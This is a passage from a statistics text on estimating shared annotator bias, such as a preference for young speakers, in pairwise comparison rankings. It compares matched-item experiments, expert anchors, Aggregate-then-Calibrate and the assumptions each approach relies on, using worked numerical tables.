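Half the difference between the two log-odds is 0.5, which is the bias towards young people. Half their sum is 0.2, which is how much friendlier X is than Y.

Fang and colleagues explain that if a characteristic of an item is the same in every comparison, its effect can't be separated from the item's score unless the researcher adds a constraint. If the characteristic varies enough between comparisons, a model can estimate its effect separately. Position bias is identifiable for this reason, and swapping the pictures makes the effect of age identifiable too.

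The average gap between women and men on openness in the First Impressions data is small, at 0.155 logits. For text, an experiment with about 1,300 independent comparisons between equally good comments would detect a bias of that size four times out of five. The organizers used 321,684 comparisons, about 250 times as many.

Matching is much harder for videos, because nobody can change a speaker's age or gender without also changing the face and voice. Editing software might make the speaker look unnatural, and annotators could react to that instead. Two actors can read the same script, but they will still differ in other ways, so the researcher would need many actors. Even a successful experiment measures only the bias that the change triggers, and seeing a young face next to a comment may affect annotators less than watching a young person talk for 15 seconds.

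### Using expert anchors

Experts can also provide the missing number by judging some pairs with one item from each group. If experts put young speakers 0.1 logits ahead and crowd workers put them 0.5 ahead, the crowd favors young speakers by 0.4 logits more than the experts do. With 400 independent expert comparisons between well-matched speakers, the gap estimated from the experts' judgments has a standard error of about 0.1 logits.

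Before subtracting, the researcher should check that the experts' and the crowd's scores are on the same scale. Experts who judge more consistently will have larger gaps between item scores, even within a group of items, where bias plays no part. If the experts' gaps within groups are twice as large as the crowd's, the researcher should halve the experts' gap between groups. The larger problem is that experts may share the crowd's bias, in which case the comparison shows no difference and the bias remains.

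### Combining human rankings with a model's scores

Aggregate-then-Calibrate, a method by Xie and colleagues, also uses a second source of information, but for a different purpose. It first combines people's comparisons into a ranking, allowing for differences in their reliability. It then changes a predictive model's scores as little as needed to make them follow that ranking. Suppose people rank four items from lowest to highest, and the model scores them 3, 5, 4 and 8. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 8.

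It has been proved that, with high probability, the method's adjusted scores are closer to the truth than the model's own scores. The proof allows the model's scores to be systematically biased, but it assumes that the human consensus equals the true scores plus random errors that average zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover a bias that annotators share. The proof also assumes that the human ranking is completely correct, and a shared bias can make it wrong no matter how many comparisons people make.

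In that case, the method can make accurate scores less accurate. Suppose an older speaker has a true score of 0.2 and a young speaker 0, and the model estimates both exactly. Annotators with a bias of 0.5 rank the young speaker higher. The method then sets both scores to 0.1, replacing a correct order with a tie.

The experiments don't involve groups either. One used the reading-difficulty comparisons from the previous section, and the model learned from some of the true reading levels, with errors added to them. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one.

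| How the human ranking was made | People alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version that models reliability | 0.375 | 0.399 | 0.410 |
| Plain BTL | 0.340 | 0.399 | 0.373 |

With plain BTL, the combined ranking was less accurate than the model's. In a second experiment, 300 people ranked images by the number of dots in them, and the combined ranking was more accurate than either source alone. People have little reason to favor one group of dots over another, so neither experiment shows how the method would handle prejudice.

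### Three sets of scores from the same choices

The earlier example of Ana and Ben shows why the missing number matters. Suppose A and B are young, C and D are older, and Ana and Ben each compare every pair many times. Both see A as 1 logit friendlier than B, and C as 1 logit friendlier than D. But Ana's choices put young speakers 0.8 logits above older ones on average, while Ben's put them 0.2 logits below.

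One researcher sets the average bias to zero, and another assumes that the groups are equally friendly. A third runs an experiment with matched items and finds that Ben is fair and Ana has a bias of 1.

| | Average bias is zero | Groups are equal | Matched items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bias | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Ben's bias | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| A (young) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B (young) | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
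| C (older) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D (older) | −0.65 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

A ranks first in the first column, ties with C in the second and ranks second in the third, although all three sets of scores fit the choices equally well. A plain BTL fit to the pooled choices puts the young speakers about 0.28 logits ahead, almost the same as the lead of 0.3 in the first column. Estimating each annotator's bias changes this lead very little because the assumption that the biases average zero leaves any shared bias in the scores.

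The third researcher needed to test only one annotator. The choices already show that Ana favors young speakers by 1 logit more than Ben does, so measuring Ben's bias also determines Ana's. In a large study, a matched experiment with a random sample of the annotators could estimate the average bias, and a model like BARP could estimate how the others differ from it.

Each approach leaves a different error in the gap between the groups.

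| Source of the missing number | What the researcher needs | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias set to zero | A record of who made each choice | The annotators' true average bias |
| Groups assumed equal | Group labels only | The true difference between the groups |
| Known values | Accurate values for some items in each group | Any difference in bias between these items and the rest |
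| Matched items | Items that can appear as members of either group | Any bias that the change doesn't trigger |
| Expert anchors | Expert comparisons between the groups | The experts' own bias |

The first two approaches take little effort, but a researcher can't tell from the comparisons how large the remaining error is. The other three require new data, and a researcher can check their results against one another. If the estimated bias is 0.5 using matched items and 0.1 using experts, the experts may share most of the bias, or the estimate from matched items may be too high.

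Even without outside evidence, a researcher can calculate how large a shared bias would have to be to change a conclusion. In the example, Ana and Ben's average bias would have to be at least 0.3 logits to erase A's lead over C, and at least 1.3 to erase its lead over D. The conclusion that A beats D is therefore much safer than the conclusion that A beats C.
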